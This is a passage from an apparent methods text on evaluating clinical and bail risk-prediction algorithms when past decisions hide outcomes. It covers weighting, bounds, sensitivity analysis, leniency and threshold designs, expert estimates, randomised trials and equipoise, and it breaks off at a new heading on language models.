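Plotting the propensities of treated and untreated patients shows where the two groups do not overlap. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) includes such a plot for a COVID-19 model and reports excluding 19 people with propensities above 0.7. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a propensity model that predicts treatment very well is a sign of poor overlap. But overlap can also be poor when the AUC is moderate. When every frail patient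 has follow-up, the propensity model's AUC is only 0.79, yet half of the flagged patients have no untreated counterpart.

An evaluator who weights patients should report the largest weight, the effective sample size and any cap on the weights. In the example, the 20 untreated frail patients carry half of the total weight, so a few errors in their records could shift the result by several points.

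After weighting, the untreated patients should resemble all flagged patients, a property called balance. Frail patients make up 25% of the untreated before weighting and 50% afterwards, which matches the full group. If the propensity model ignores frailty, every untreated patient gets a weight of 5 and the share stays at 25%. The balance check should also cover variables outside the propensity model, such as age or distance from the hospital.

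Analysts can check the weighting by comparing treated and untreated patients on an outcome that treatment can't affect. For example, a follow-up appointment can't change how many times a patient was admitted in the previous year. If the weighted untreated patients had fewer earlier admissions than the weighted treated ones, they were probably healthier in some way that the weights missed. Tjandra and colleagues recommend related tests that use a treatment known to have no effect, or an invented one, to see whether the analysis finds an effect anyway. Passing these tests doesn't rule out unrecorded reasons for treatment, which need separate methods.

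It also helps to run several methods and compare the results. Boyer and colleagues estimated how well a cardiovascular model would predict risk if nobody took statins, using data on 4,149 people from a US heart study. The model's mean squared error was 0.069 before adjusting for statin use. After adjustment, it was 0.086 with outcome modelling, 0.109 with weighting and 0.090 with the doubly robust method. They concluded that at least one of the underlying models was probably wrong. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, estimated the effect of lowering high blood pressure in a New Zealand cohort. The median cardiovascular risk was 4.9%, and lowering blood pressure reduced it to between 3.2% and 4.5%, depending on which causal estimate they used.

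Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. An evaluator who left frailty out of both models would get 40% from all three methods.

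## Handling decisions that the records do not explain

Suppose the clinicians could see who was frail but nobody wrote it down. The evaluator now knows only that 84 of the 320 flagged patients with follow-up returned, as did 32 of the 80 without it. The adjustment methods would still put the return rate without follow-up at 40%, even if the true rate were 20% or 80%. The evaluator can't adjust for frailty, but can work out how far from 40% the true rate might be. The records may also contain cases in which something other than the patient's condition decided who got an appointment.

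### Selective labels in bail decisions

Many of the methods for this problem come from research on bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have offended or missed a court date. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, point out that outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample.

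Judges probably also know things about defendants that are not in the data, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. A judge might release a man with a long criminal record because his sister came to court and promised to drive him to the hearing. An evaluator who used his outcome to estimate the risk of detained men with similar records would probably underestimate that risk.

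The records can also hide that an outcome is missing. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that detained defendants attend court because they are detained. If an analyst codes them as "appeared", an algorithm will learn that the people judges trusted least are the most reliable.

Setting bail is different from detaining someone. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) explains that defendants who can't post bail themselves may wait in jail or pay a bondsman a steep fee to post it for them. Some defendants given bail therefore have a meaningful outcome on record, but it shows how they behaved with money at stake, not how they would have behaved if released without conditions.

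Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels even in their randomised bail trial, because randomising whether judges see a score doesn't reveal what detained defendants would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to use data from the decision system that the evaluator wants to improve.

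### Bounds on the untreated PPV

In the readmission example, the records do not show whether the 320 patients with appointments would have returned without them. If none would have, the untreated PPV is 32 out of 400, or 8%. If all would have, it is 352 out of 400, or 88%. The range is 80 percentage points wide because clinicians treated 80% of the flagged patients. Assumptions can narrow it, but recording more patients under the same practice would not.

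| Assumption | How many of the 320 would have returned without follow-up | Untreated PPV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 320 | 8% to 88% |
| Follow-up never causes a readmission | 84 to 320, because 84 returned despite follow-up | 29% to 88% |
| Clinicians follow up patients at higher risk | 128 to 320, because at least 40% would have returned, as among the untreated | 40% to 88% |

The assumption that follow-up never causes a readmission is plausible for most patients, but a doctor at a follow-up appointment might find an infection and send the patient back to hospital. If 16 of the 84 readmissions happened this way, and those patients would otherwise have stayed at home, the lower bound would be 25% instead of 29%.

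The last assumption is believable because clinicians are supposed to follow up the patients at higher risk, but other things also affect who gets an appointment. Patients who turn one down may be sicker than those who accept, and a busy clinician may book the patients who seem likely to attend. The evaluator can look for evidence in the recorded variables. If patients with appointments are older and had more admissions in the previous year, they are more likely to be at higher risk in unrecorded ways too. The assumption would be wrong for some treatments, such as ECMO. Doctors offer it to patients with better prospects, so those who go without it tend to be at higher risk.

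The bounds also have sampling error. The 40% comes from 80 patients and has a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 51%, so a cautious evaluator would put the lower bound at about 30%.

Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. A hospital may want to keep the algorithm as long as at least one in five flagged patients would be readmitted without follow-up. It can do so if it accepts that follow-up doesn't cause readmissions. A hospital checking a vendor's claim of 50% needs a more precise estimate.

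### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* applies one to bail decisions, allowing for an unrecorded variable that influences both the judge's decision and whether the defendant fails to appear.

For readmission, the evaluator could assume that half of the flagged patients have some unrecorded trait, and that clinicians follow up 90% of the patients with it and 70% of the others. The 80 untreated patients then include 20 with the trait and 60 without it. The risks the evaluator assumes for these two groups must together produce the 32 returns recorded among them.

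| Untreated risk with the trait | Untreated risk without it | Untreated PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 55% | 35% | 45% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% |

The row with 70% and 30% is the true one, and the trait is frailty. The evaluator can't tell which row is true, but can see that a trait of this kind could not raise the untreated PPV above 60%. If clinicians responded to the trait more strongly, following up 98% of patients with it and 62% of the others, the limit would rise to 68%.

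Rambachan and colleagues argue that it can be hard to reason about how unrecorded factors influenced other people's past decisions. Their framework instead sets limits on how much the average outcome could differ between people who have the same recorded characteristics but differ in whether their outcome is on record. In the readmission example, 52.5% of the patients with appointments would have returned without them, compared with 40% of the patients who had none, a difference of 12.5 points. Each point of this difference changes the untreated PPV by 0.8 points, because 80% of the patients had appointments.

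The evaluator can then find the "breakdown" level, at which the conclusion no longer holds. If the hospital needs an untreated PPV of at least 35%, the algorithm falls short only if the patients given appointments would have returned less than 34% of the time without them. Clinicians would have to be giving appointments to patients whose risk of returning without one is over 6 percentage points lower than that of the patients they send home without one. Discharge staff could say whether that is plausible.

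Rambachan and colleagues applied the idea to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, which sees defaults only among people who took out a loan. When they ignored unrecorded factors, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes than for those with lower incomes. They then calculated how much unrecorded confounding would make this gap disappear, leaving readers to judge whether that much is plausible. This is difficult to judge for loans because an analyst may know how the bank decides whom to offer a loan but not why some applicants turn it down.

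If a randomised trial covers similar patients, the evaluator can measure the bias instead of assuming its size. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, also use the trial to look for the cause of the bias. Hidden confounding tends to produce the largest bias among patients whose treatment is hardest to predict from the records, and selective inclusion in the study among those whose inclusion is hardest to predict.

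### Comparing algorithms on fairness and accuracy

Regulators and courts often want to know whether a better algorithm was available. Under US employment law, for example, a selection procedure that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how to answer such questions when outcomes are missing.

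Each algorithm has an average error in each of two groups and a gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm improves one of these three numbers without making another worse.

When outcomes are missing, each algorithm's error rate is known only as a range, and comparing two ranges can mislead. Suppose two bail algorithms disagree about only ten defendants, and judges released all ten. Each algorithm's error rate might range over 30 percentage points because the detained defendants' outcomes are unknown, yet the ten known outcomes show which algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Liu, Molinari and Velez therefore compare an algorithm with its alternatives under the same assumed outcomes, and repeat this for every set of outcomes that the data allow.

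Their main result makes no assumption about how judges chose whom to release. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by the gap between the two groups in the share flagged. In some cases the existing algorithm is off the fairness-accuracy frontier whatever the missing outcomes are. In those cases they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair for every possible set of missing outcomes.

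Such a guarantee is possible because a few missing outcomes often can't change which classification is better. If judges released 80 of 100 similar defendants and 8 of those 80 offended, then between 8 and 28 of the 100 would have offended if all had been released. An algorithm that flags all 100 therefore makes at least 72 errors, and one that flags none makes at most 28. If judges had released only 40, of whom 4 offended, the number who would have offended could be from 4 to 64, and either algorithm might be better. To avoid widening the gap between the groups, the alternative could remove the flag from the same share of each group.

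If exchangeability and positivity hold, the frontier can be estimated exactly, and Liu, Molinari and Velez do this with inverse propensity weighting. Their draft of October 2026 has no application to real data, so it is unclear how often real records would rule out an existing algorithm. They also assume that the algorithm alone determines the decision. A judge who can overrule it might make better decisions with an algorithm that isn't on the frontier.

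### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Courts often assign cases to judges by rota, so which judge a defendant gets has little to do with the defendant. Some judges release more people than others, but their cases should be alike on average, so a lenient judge's records include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have detained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 10 fail to appear. The evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the algorithm's score and treats the 20 with the highest scores as detained, which leaves 70 released. If 12 of those 20 had failed to appear, 6 failures remain among the 70. The algorithm then has fewer failures to appear than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the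 comparison uses only known outcomes.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known application, and it uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges as one of several strategies. In its simulation, release decisions based on an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who is released, but judges who see a score may not follow it.

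Contraction also leaves the lenient judge's ten detained defendants in jail. If the algorithm would have released four of them in place of four others, the evaluator would know the outcomes of only 66 of the 70 people the algorithm releases. If 6 of those 66 failed, the total could be from 6 to 10 failures, and at 10 the algorithm would have no advantage over the strict judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic for this kind of evaluation. Rambachan and colleagues describe its result as a single point in the range of values that the data allow.

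A more cautious evaluator can use the assignment to narrow that range. Suppose two discharge teams at the hospital each see 400 flagged patients, and the rota decides which team a patient gets. One team books as in the main example, which gives bounds of 8% to 88%. The other books only 160 appointments, as clinicians did before the algorithm was introduced, and 104 of its 240 untreated patients return, which gives bounds of 26% to 66%. Because the rota makes the two groups alike, the untreated PPV must lie within both ranges, so it is between 26% and 66%. If the second team also gives its appointments to the patients at higher risk, the lower bound rises to 43%, the return rate among its untreated patients.

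Some researchers go further and extrapolate to a decision-maker who treats nobody. The return rate among untreated patients is 40% for the team that leaves 20% of its patients untreated and 43% for the team that leaves 60% untreated. A straight line through these points reaches 47% when nobody is treated, 3 points below the true rate. Nothing in the data shows that the line should be straight, and the estimate depends more on that assumption the further the most lenient team is from treating nobody.

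These comparisons fail if the rota isn't random, for example because one judge takes the weekend shifts or specialises in drug cases. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the charges and criminal records of each judge's defendants. A harder problem is that decision-makers may differ in more than how often they detain or treat people. If the team that books fewer appointments also explains medication more carefully, its patients will return less often for reasons unrelated to follow-up, and the bounds will be wrong.

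Some estimates also assume monotonicity, meaning that strict judges detain everyone whom lenient judges would detain, plus others. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely when the variation comes from assigning cases to different people. One judge may be strict about burglary and lenient about drugs, while another does the opposite. The bounds for the two discharge teams don't need this assumption.

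### Cases on either side of an alert threshold

An alert threshold creates another natural comparison, which statisticians call regression discontinuity. Patients who score just below the threshold are almost the same as those who score just above it, but only the higher-scoring group triggers an alert. If the two groups' outcomes differ sharply, the alert is the likely reason.

Suppose 100 patients score just below the hospital's threshold and 100 just above it, and all have a 30% risk of readmission if untreated. In the lower group, nobody has an appointment and 30 are readmitted. In the upper group, 80 have an appointment and 18 are readmitted. The alert therefore prevents about 12 readmissions per 100 patients, or 15 per 100 appointments. Because nobody in the lower group is treated, its readmission rate also shows whether the algorithm is calibrated near the threshold.

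A strict rule such as the LACE cut-off makes weighting impossible, but it suits this design well because the jump in treatment at the cut-off makes the comparison sharper.

The result applies only near the threshold, where patients have an untreated risk of 30%, so it can't show that follow-up lowers the risk of frail patients by 35 points. Few patients have scores close to the threshold, so the estimate is also imprecise. With 100 patients on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point estimate runs from about 0 to 24. Including patients further from the threshold gives more data but makes the two groups less alike.

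The comparison can also fail if something else changes at the same score, such as an insurer's payment for home nursing. Clinicians who know the threshold may add a diagnosis to raise the score of a patient they are worried about, which puts sicker patients just above the threshold. An unusually large number of scores just above the threshold is a warning sign of this. If clinicians see the score itself and respond to it gradually, there may be no jump in treatment to study.

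As with a display trial, a small difference at the threshold can occur even when the predictions are good. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System had little or no effect on students' success, but the schools may have had no effective help to offer.

### Asking experts about unseen outcomes

If every decision-maker makes the same choice, there is no natural variation to use. For example, some defendants are ineligible for bail, so no judge ever releases anyone like them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the missing outcomes in such cases with the outcome that the consistent choice implies. The accuracy of the result then depends on the decision-makers' shared judgement. If clinicians followed up all 200 frail patients, this method would count all 200 as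 returns and give an untreated PPV of 65%, although 60 of them would have stayed out of hospital without follow-up.

Researchers in Pittsburgh asked experts about each case instead. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma and depend on life support, which doctors and families may withdraw if recovery seems unlikely. The patient then dies, so nobody learns whether the prognosis was right. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one hospital. 620 regained consciousness and survived to discharge, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital unresponsive. It is uncertain whether the other 1,431 would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because the neurological outlook seemed poor, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The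 recovery rate is 26% if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86% if all could.

At least three of 38 international experts reviewed each case. They met in small groups by video, saw the original brain scans and could ask for more information from the health record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time.

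In 36% of the cases (518 patients), every expert put the chance of recovery below 1%. In 16%, every expert put it at 1% or more, and in the other 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. Every expert put it below 5% for another 470 patients and below 10% for another 240. Even if each of these patients had the highest chance in their band and all of the remaining 203 would have recovered, only about 256 more patients would have recovered. The estimates therefore narrow the range for the recovery rate from 26–86% to 26–37%.

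That calculation is valid only if the experts' estimates are right, and nobody can check this for the patients who matter. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had in fact recovered, without telling the experts. The experts' median answer for these patients was the highest on the scale, a chance of recovery above 50%, and no answer was below 25%. This shows that experts recognise patients who will do well, but a panel that gave everyone a high chance would also have passed this test. The test doesn't show whether a patient rated at 1% had a 1% or a 10% chance.

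The experts also knew that the uncertain patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support prevents doctors from finding out that they were too pessimistic. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than the others. This may be because doctors there are more pessimistic, or because they knew more about the hospital's care.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to evaluate prediction models, with data from almost the same patients. They scored each model separately on the 1,068 patients with a known outcome and the 1,429 without. For the first group they used the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (lower is better).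 For the second they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate.

| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately adjusted towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly adjusted towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

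The AUC is almost the same for all three models, so an evaluator who looked only at AUC on known outcomes would miss that they disagree greatly about more than half of the patients. The model trained only on known outcomes predicted much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. It had learned from a group in which 68% recovered, and the patients with unknown outcomes were generally in worse condition.

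Agreement with the experts does not show that a model is accurate either. The strongly adjusted model came closest to the experts partly because it predicted a low chance of recovery for everyone, including patients who recovered. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a 50% chance. Shen and colleagues treat the choice between these models as a trade-off and do not claim to have found the true chances of recovery.

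Expert estimates can cast doubt on a common assumption, such as that everyone who died after the withdrawal of life support would have died anyway. They can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in the known outcomes. They can't show which model is right about patients whose outcomes are unknown, because a model trained to match the experts will repeat any mistake the experts share.

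The hospital could test a panel's judgement of readmissions more strictly by giving it the records of the 80 flagged patients who had no follow-up, with their outcomes hidden. It could add up the panel's estimates of each patient's chance of returning and compare the total with the 32 who did, then repeat the comparison separately for the patients the panel rated high-risk and low-risk. The test would include both patients who returned and patients who did not, but the hospital would still learn little about how well the panel judges patients so frail that clinicians never send them home without an appointment.

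## Randomising treatment for all or some cases

To learn how its frailest patients do without follow-up, the hospital has to send some of them home without an appointment. If it chooses them at random, it no longer has to work out why each patient went untreated, a problem that made the records hard to use.

### Why known probabilities replace the untestable assumption

Assigning treatment by a fair coin toss removes every arrow into treatment from the causal graph. A lottery can instead give frail patients, or patients with high scores, a better chance of an appointment. The arrows from frailty or the prediction then remain, but because the hospital set the probabilities, it can correct for their influence exactly.

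Feng and colleagues do this with the same inverse propensity weighting that evaluators use on ordinary records. With a lottery, the evaluator knows each patient's chance of an appointment, whereas with ordinary records the evaluator has to estimate it from the recorded variables. If clinicians favoured patients who lived alone and nobody recorded who lived alone, the estimate is too low for those patients and too high for the rest, so the bias stays. A lottery that doesn't use living arrangements can't favour anyone because of them, so exchangeability holds by design. The hospital can also ensure positivity by giving every patient some chance of each treatment.

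The equal coin toss leaves 100 frail patients and 100 others untreated, and its estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The estimate from ordinary records has a standard error of 5.9 points, because only 20 frail patients went untreated. The silent deployment was as precise as the coin toss, but the coin toss also protects against bias from unrecorded reasons for treating or not treating patients.

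### Favouring the recommended treatment

An equal coin toss withholds many appointments that clinicians would have booked. Feng and colleagues also consider a lottery that favours the recommended treatment, but less strongly than clinicians who follow the algorithm closely. In their simulations, this lottery allowed a decline in performance to be detected sooner only in some cases. The table shows how several lotteries would affect the 400 flagged patients.

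| Who decides | Chance of an appointment (frail; others) | Appointments | Expected readmissions | Standard error of the PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90%; 70% | 320 | 116 | 5.9 points, if frailty explains their choices |
| Equal lottery | 50%; 50% | 200 | 150 | 3.2 points |
| Lottery favouring follow-up | 80%; 80% | 320 | 120 | 5.1 points |
| Lottery that copies the clinicians' rates | 90%; 70% | 320 | 116 | 5.9 points |

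The last lottery causes no extra readmissions here, because the clinicians in the example respond only to frailty and otherwise book at random. If they also noticed who lived alone and rightly booked those patients more often, booking by lottery would lose the benefit of that knowledge and cause extra readmissions. The same unrecorded knowledge would bias the estimate from the records, so randomising harms patients most when the evaluator most needs it.

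### Randomising only the undecided cases

Some hospitals would accept randomisation only for patients about whom clinicians can't decide. Suppose there are 120 such patients among the 400, half of them frail. The frail patients in this group have an untreated risk of 60%, below the 70% for all frail patients, because clinicians were already certain about the sickest. The rest of the group have the usual 30% risk. The hospital randomly selects 60 of the 120 to go home without an appointment, and 27 of them (45%) return.

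That figure is right for the undecided patients but 5 points too low for all 400. Matching on frailty doesn't help, because the undecided frail patients are healthier than the other frail patients. To extend the result to all 400, the evaluator again has to assume exchangeability, here that clinicians' certainty is unrelated to risk.

Statisticians call a related plan a tie-breaker design. It ranks people by a score, treats everyone at the top and nobody at the bottom, and randomises the middle. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much the middle group adds when half of all people get the treatment and scores are evenly spread. If Δ is the share of people whom the lottery covers, the design is

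1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient at estimating the treatment's effect as a strict cut-off with no lottery. Randomising the middle half gives 2.3 times the efficiency, and randomising everyone gives 4 times. In other words, a full trial of 100 people provides as much information as a strict cut-off applied to 400.

These figures assume that outcomes follow one straight line against the score for treated people and another for untreated people. Everyone at the top of the ranking is treated and no one at the bottom is, so the evaluator has to rely on those lines to estimate the treatment's effect there. Owen and Varian note that giving people at each end a small chance of the opposite treatment would let the evaluator rely on the randomisation instead. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that, if the chance of treatment must never fall as the score rises,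 an optimal design needs only two probabilities, one for everyone below some threshold and a higher one for everyone above it. This is most useful when the hospital can't treat half of the patients.

A large breast cancer trial, TAILORx, used the three-part plan. A test of 21 genes gave each tumour a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the cancer would return. ECOG-ACRIN's *TAILORx trial finds most women with early breast cancer do not benefit* reports that women scoring 10 or less received hormone therapy alone, women scoring 26 or more also received chemotherapy, and those in between were randomly assigned to one of these two treatments. According to I.M. Matters (2018), the middle group made up 69% of the women with follow-up data, the low-scoring group 17% and the high-scoring group 14%.

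In the middle group, hormone therapy alone was no worse by the trial's standard, although chemotherapy may have helped some women aged 50 or younger. The trial can't compare treatments for women scoring 26 to 30, because all of them were assigned chemotherapy. *Clinical outcomes in estrogen receptor-positive early-stage breast cancer patients* says that evidence about chemotherapy for this group is still limited. An earlier analysis had found no advantage from chemotherapy at scores up to 30, so women just above the cut-off were among those whom randomising treatment could have helped most.

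### Reusing the arms of a finished trial

Some of the evidence for the test's cut-offs came from applying the test to tumour samples stored from trials that had ended before the test existed. *The Prognostic and Predictive Value of Genomic Assays* reports that chemotherapy lowered the ten-year rate of distant recurrence by 27.6 percentage points among women scoring 31 or more and by 1.1 points among those scoring below 18.

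Anyone with a prediction model can do the same if the trial recorded the model's inputs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that each arm can be used to test only predictions of outcomes under the treatment given in that arm. To test predictions of untreated risk, the evaluator needs the arm that received a placebo or no treatment.

In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested a model that uses biopsy images and clinical data to predict which men benefit from adding four months of hormone therapy to radiotherapy. They built the model on data from other trials, fixed it and its cut-off, and then applied it to a trial that had randomised 1,974 men to radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy. Of these men, 1,594 had usable slides. The table gives the share whose cancer had spread to distant parts of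 the body within 15 years.

| Model's prediction | Men | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| Little or no benefit | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| All men | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% |

The trial can also be used to estimate what would happen if doctors followed the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest averaging the outcomes of patients whose random treatment happened to match the model's advice. Here, those are the men with a predicted benefit who got the drugs and the men without one who didn't. Their rate, weighted by the size of each group, is 6.2%, compared with 5.9% if every man had the drugs. Following the model would therefore spare about two-thirds of the men the side effects but raise the rate by 0.3 percentage points.

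There are reasons for caution. The model did not identify men who gained more in overall survival, though most deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer, which makes such a difference hard to detect. The two biostatisticians who ran the final test worked for Artera, which also employed several of the model's developers. No doctor in the trial saw the model's advice, so the 6.2% figure is based on the assumption that doctors would always follow it.

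Reuse can also go wrong if researchers try many models or cut-offs on the same trial and report the best. *Biomarker-Guided Repurposing of Chemotherapeutic Drugs for Cancer Therapy* recommends that researchers have samples from a large majority of the patients, state the hypothesis and fix the test beforehand, check that there are enough cases, and ideally repeat the result in a second trial. *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies* warns that running a new trial instead can take so many years that the marker may be obsolete by the end.

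### Biases that randomisation leaves in place

Randomisation determines only which treatment a patient is assigned, so people's decisions about who enters the trial, whether patients get the assigned treatment and how the outcome is recorded can still bias the result. The table shows how much some of these biases would change the result when an equal coin toss assigns treatment.

| What goes wrong | Estimated untreated PPV (true value 50%) | What helps |
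|---|---|---|
| Half of the frail patients refuse to take part | 43% | Record who refuses, and weight the rest to match all flagged patients |
| A fifth of the untreated frail patients get an appointment anyway | 47% | Log every appointment and the reason for it |
| A fifth of the untreated patients who return go to another hospital | 40% | Phone every patient after 30 days |
| Assessors who know that patients had no appointment count ten planned returns as unplanned | 55% | Hide the assignment from the assessors |

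Weighting corrects for refusals only if the refusers resemble the participants with the same recorded characteristics. Narrow eligibility rules cause a similar problem. Coquet, Bievre and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model*, found that survival models trained on trials of advanced prostate cancer did not generalise to patients in ordinary hospital records. The two populations and the variables available for each differed substantially. Trial patients may also receive better care than usual, a concern that *The development and validation of prognostic models for overall survival* raises about its own data, so their risk could be lower than that of similar patients elsewhere.

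Staff sometimes override the random assignment out of kindness. Owen and Varian recall an experiment in the Scottish county of Lanarkshire, described in 1931, that gave schoolchildren a daily ration of milk. Some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most, which badly damaged the comparison. An evaluator who drops the overridden cases brings confounding back, because the people left untreated are those staff worried about least. Keeping these cases in their assigned groups preserves the comparison between the arms. But the untreated arm then shows the risk when staff are told not to book follow-up appointments and sometimes book them anyway, which is not quite the risk without follow-up.

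Missing outcomes can distort the estimated effect of treatment as well as the PPV. Suppose follow-up appointments lower the risk of readmission from 50% to 25%. If the hospital hears about every readmission among patients with appointments but misses a fifth of those among patients without them, the risk seems to fall only from 40% to 25%.

Trials can also be too small. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 44% to 56%, and narrowing it to 3 points on either side would take about 1,800 flagged patients. For a subgroup of 40, the standard error would be about 11 points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that single trials are generally too small for models with many patient characteristics.

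Finally, the model may change before the trial ends. If the trial saved the model's inputs, the evaluator can run the new version on the same patients, because the randomisation is valid however accurate the model is. But if the trial randomised only patients whom the old version flagged, it will have no randomised data on patients whom only the new version flags.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, analyse this problem for trials that randomise hospitals to use a model or not. They assume that the same alert never does more harm when it comes from a more accurate model, and that patients without an alert fare as they would with no model. A finished trial then gives bounds on the outcomes under an updated model. The bounds are informative if the updated model has a higher alert threshold, because the trial included alerts for all the patients that model would flag. If the threshold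 is lower, the trial contains no alerts for the newly flagged patients, so it can't bound their outcomes under the updated model.

Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in a trial, which also lets researchers test both assumptions. They warn against adopting an updated model just because it is more accurate. In their simulation, one new model was right 62.5% of the time and another 47.5%, but 48% of patients survived with the first and 71% with the second. The first model issued many of its alerts for patients so obviously ill that an alert added little.

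### When a hospital may assign treatment by chance

A doctor owes each patient competent care, but random assignment ignores what the doctor thinks is best. The usual ethical test is clinical equipoise, which permits a trial if the expert community disagrees or is uncertain about which treatment is better. Hey, London and colleagues defended this test in a 2017 *BMJ* debate, about 30 years after it was proposed.

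In the readmission trial, the uncertainty that justifies randomising has to be about whether follow-up helps patients. Uncertainty about the algorithm's accuracy doesn't justify withholding an appointment. If experts agree that frail patients need one, the test rules out an equal coin toss for them, even though the evaluator most wants to know their untreated risk. If experts disagree about the other patients, the hospital may randomise them.

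The argument for judging by the whole community is that an individual doctor's confidence can be misplaced. For example, many doctors could have cited the records on hormone therapy and heart disease that a trial later contradicted. A community standard also lets a hospital randomise more patients than the few a particular doctor is undecided about, so the sample is less selective.

One objection to the test is that the doctor may know something about this patient that the experts don't. Another is that nine experts out of ten might favour the same treatment, and the test doesn't say whether that is enough disagreement. The test can also seem too strict, because a patient might accept some risk of nausea to help later patients even if doctors agree that an anti-nausea drug works. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals may accept a lottery for such a drug, because nausea after surgery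 isn't life-threatening. That argument depends on the patient's informed consent and on the harm being small, so it doesn't extend to an avoidable readmission of a frail patient.

Doctors may be reluctant to recruit patients even when a trial passes the test. Donovan, de Salis and colleagues (2014), in *The intellectual challenges and emotional consequences of equipoise*, studied doctors recruiting for six randomised trials, all of which recruited poorly. Most of the doctors accepted that the wider profession was uncertain but admitted to "hunches" about particular treatments and patients, some of which undermined recruitment. Training and support helped. A trial that loses patients this way is left increasingly with the cases doctors are undecided about, so it has the limits described above.

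A shortage of appointments makes a lottery easier to defend. If the clinic has room for only 200 of the 400 flagged patients, half will miss out however the hospital chooses. Giving every place to a frail patient would lead to 130 readmissions, compared with 150 under an equal lottery. The lottery is therefore worse than choosing patients directly if the hospital knows who benefits most, but it is no worse than first come, first served if the order in which patients are discharged is unrelated to their risk.

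Equipoise can also end. Once the trial shows that follow-up halves readmissions, the hospital can't keep withholding it just to evaluate the algorithm. In pretrial justice, randomising is a problem from the start, because a court could hardly jail defendants at random.

### Joining a small experiment to a large log

Because of these limits, an evaluator will often have a small experiment and thousands of ordinary records. Suppose the hospital randomises 100 flagged patients, which leaves about 50 untreated and gives the PPV estimate a standard error of 7 points. The hospital's log contains 800 untreated patients, of whom 60% of the frail and 20% of the others returned. Both rates are 10 points too low because clinicians had unrecorded reasons for booking appointments. Adjusting the log for frailty therefore gives a PPV of 40%, when the true value is 50%.

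Pooling the two samples and adjusting for frailty gives about 41%, because the log is so much larger that its bias dominates the estimate. A better method uses the log to predict how risk varies between patients, and the experiment to correct those predictions. Suppose that, by bad luck, 30 of the 50 untreated patients in the experiment are frail. Of the 50, 27 return, so the experiment alone gives 54%. The rates from the log predict 22 returns for the same patients, which is 5 too few, or 10 percentage points. Adding those 10 points to the log's estimate of 40% gives the correct 50%.

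Using the log corrected for the unlucky draw without introducing the log's bias, but the standard error falls only from about 7.1 points to 6.5. Frailty explains a small part of who returns, so most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 randomised patients.

### Language models whose users choose them

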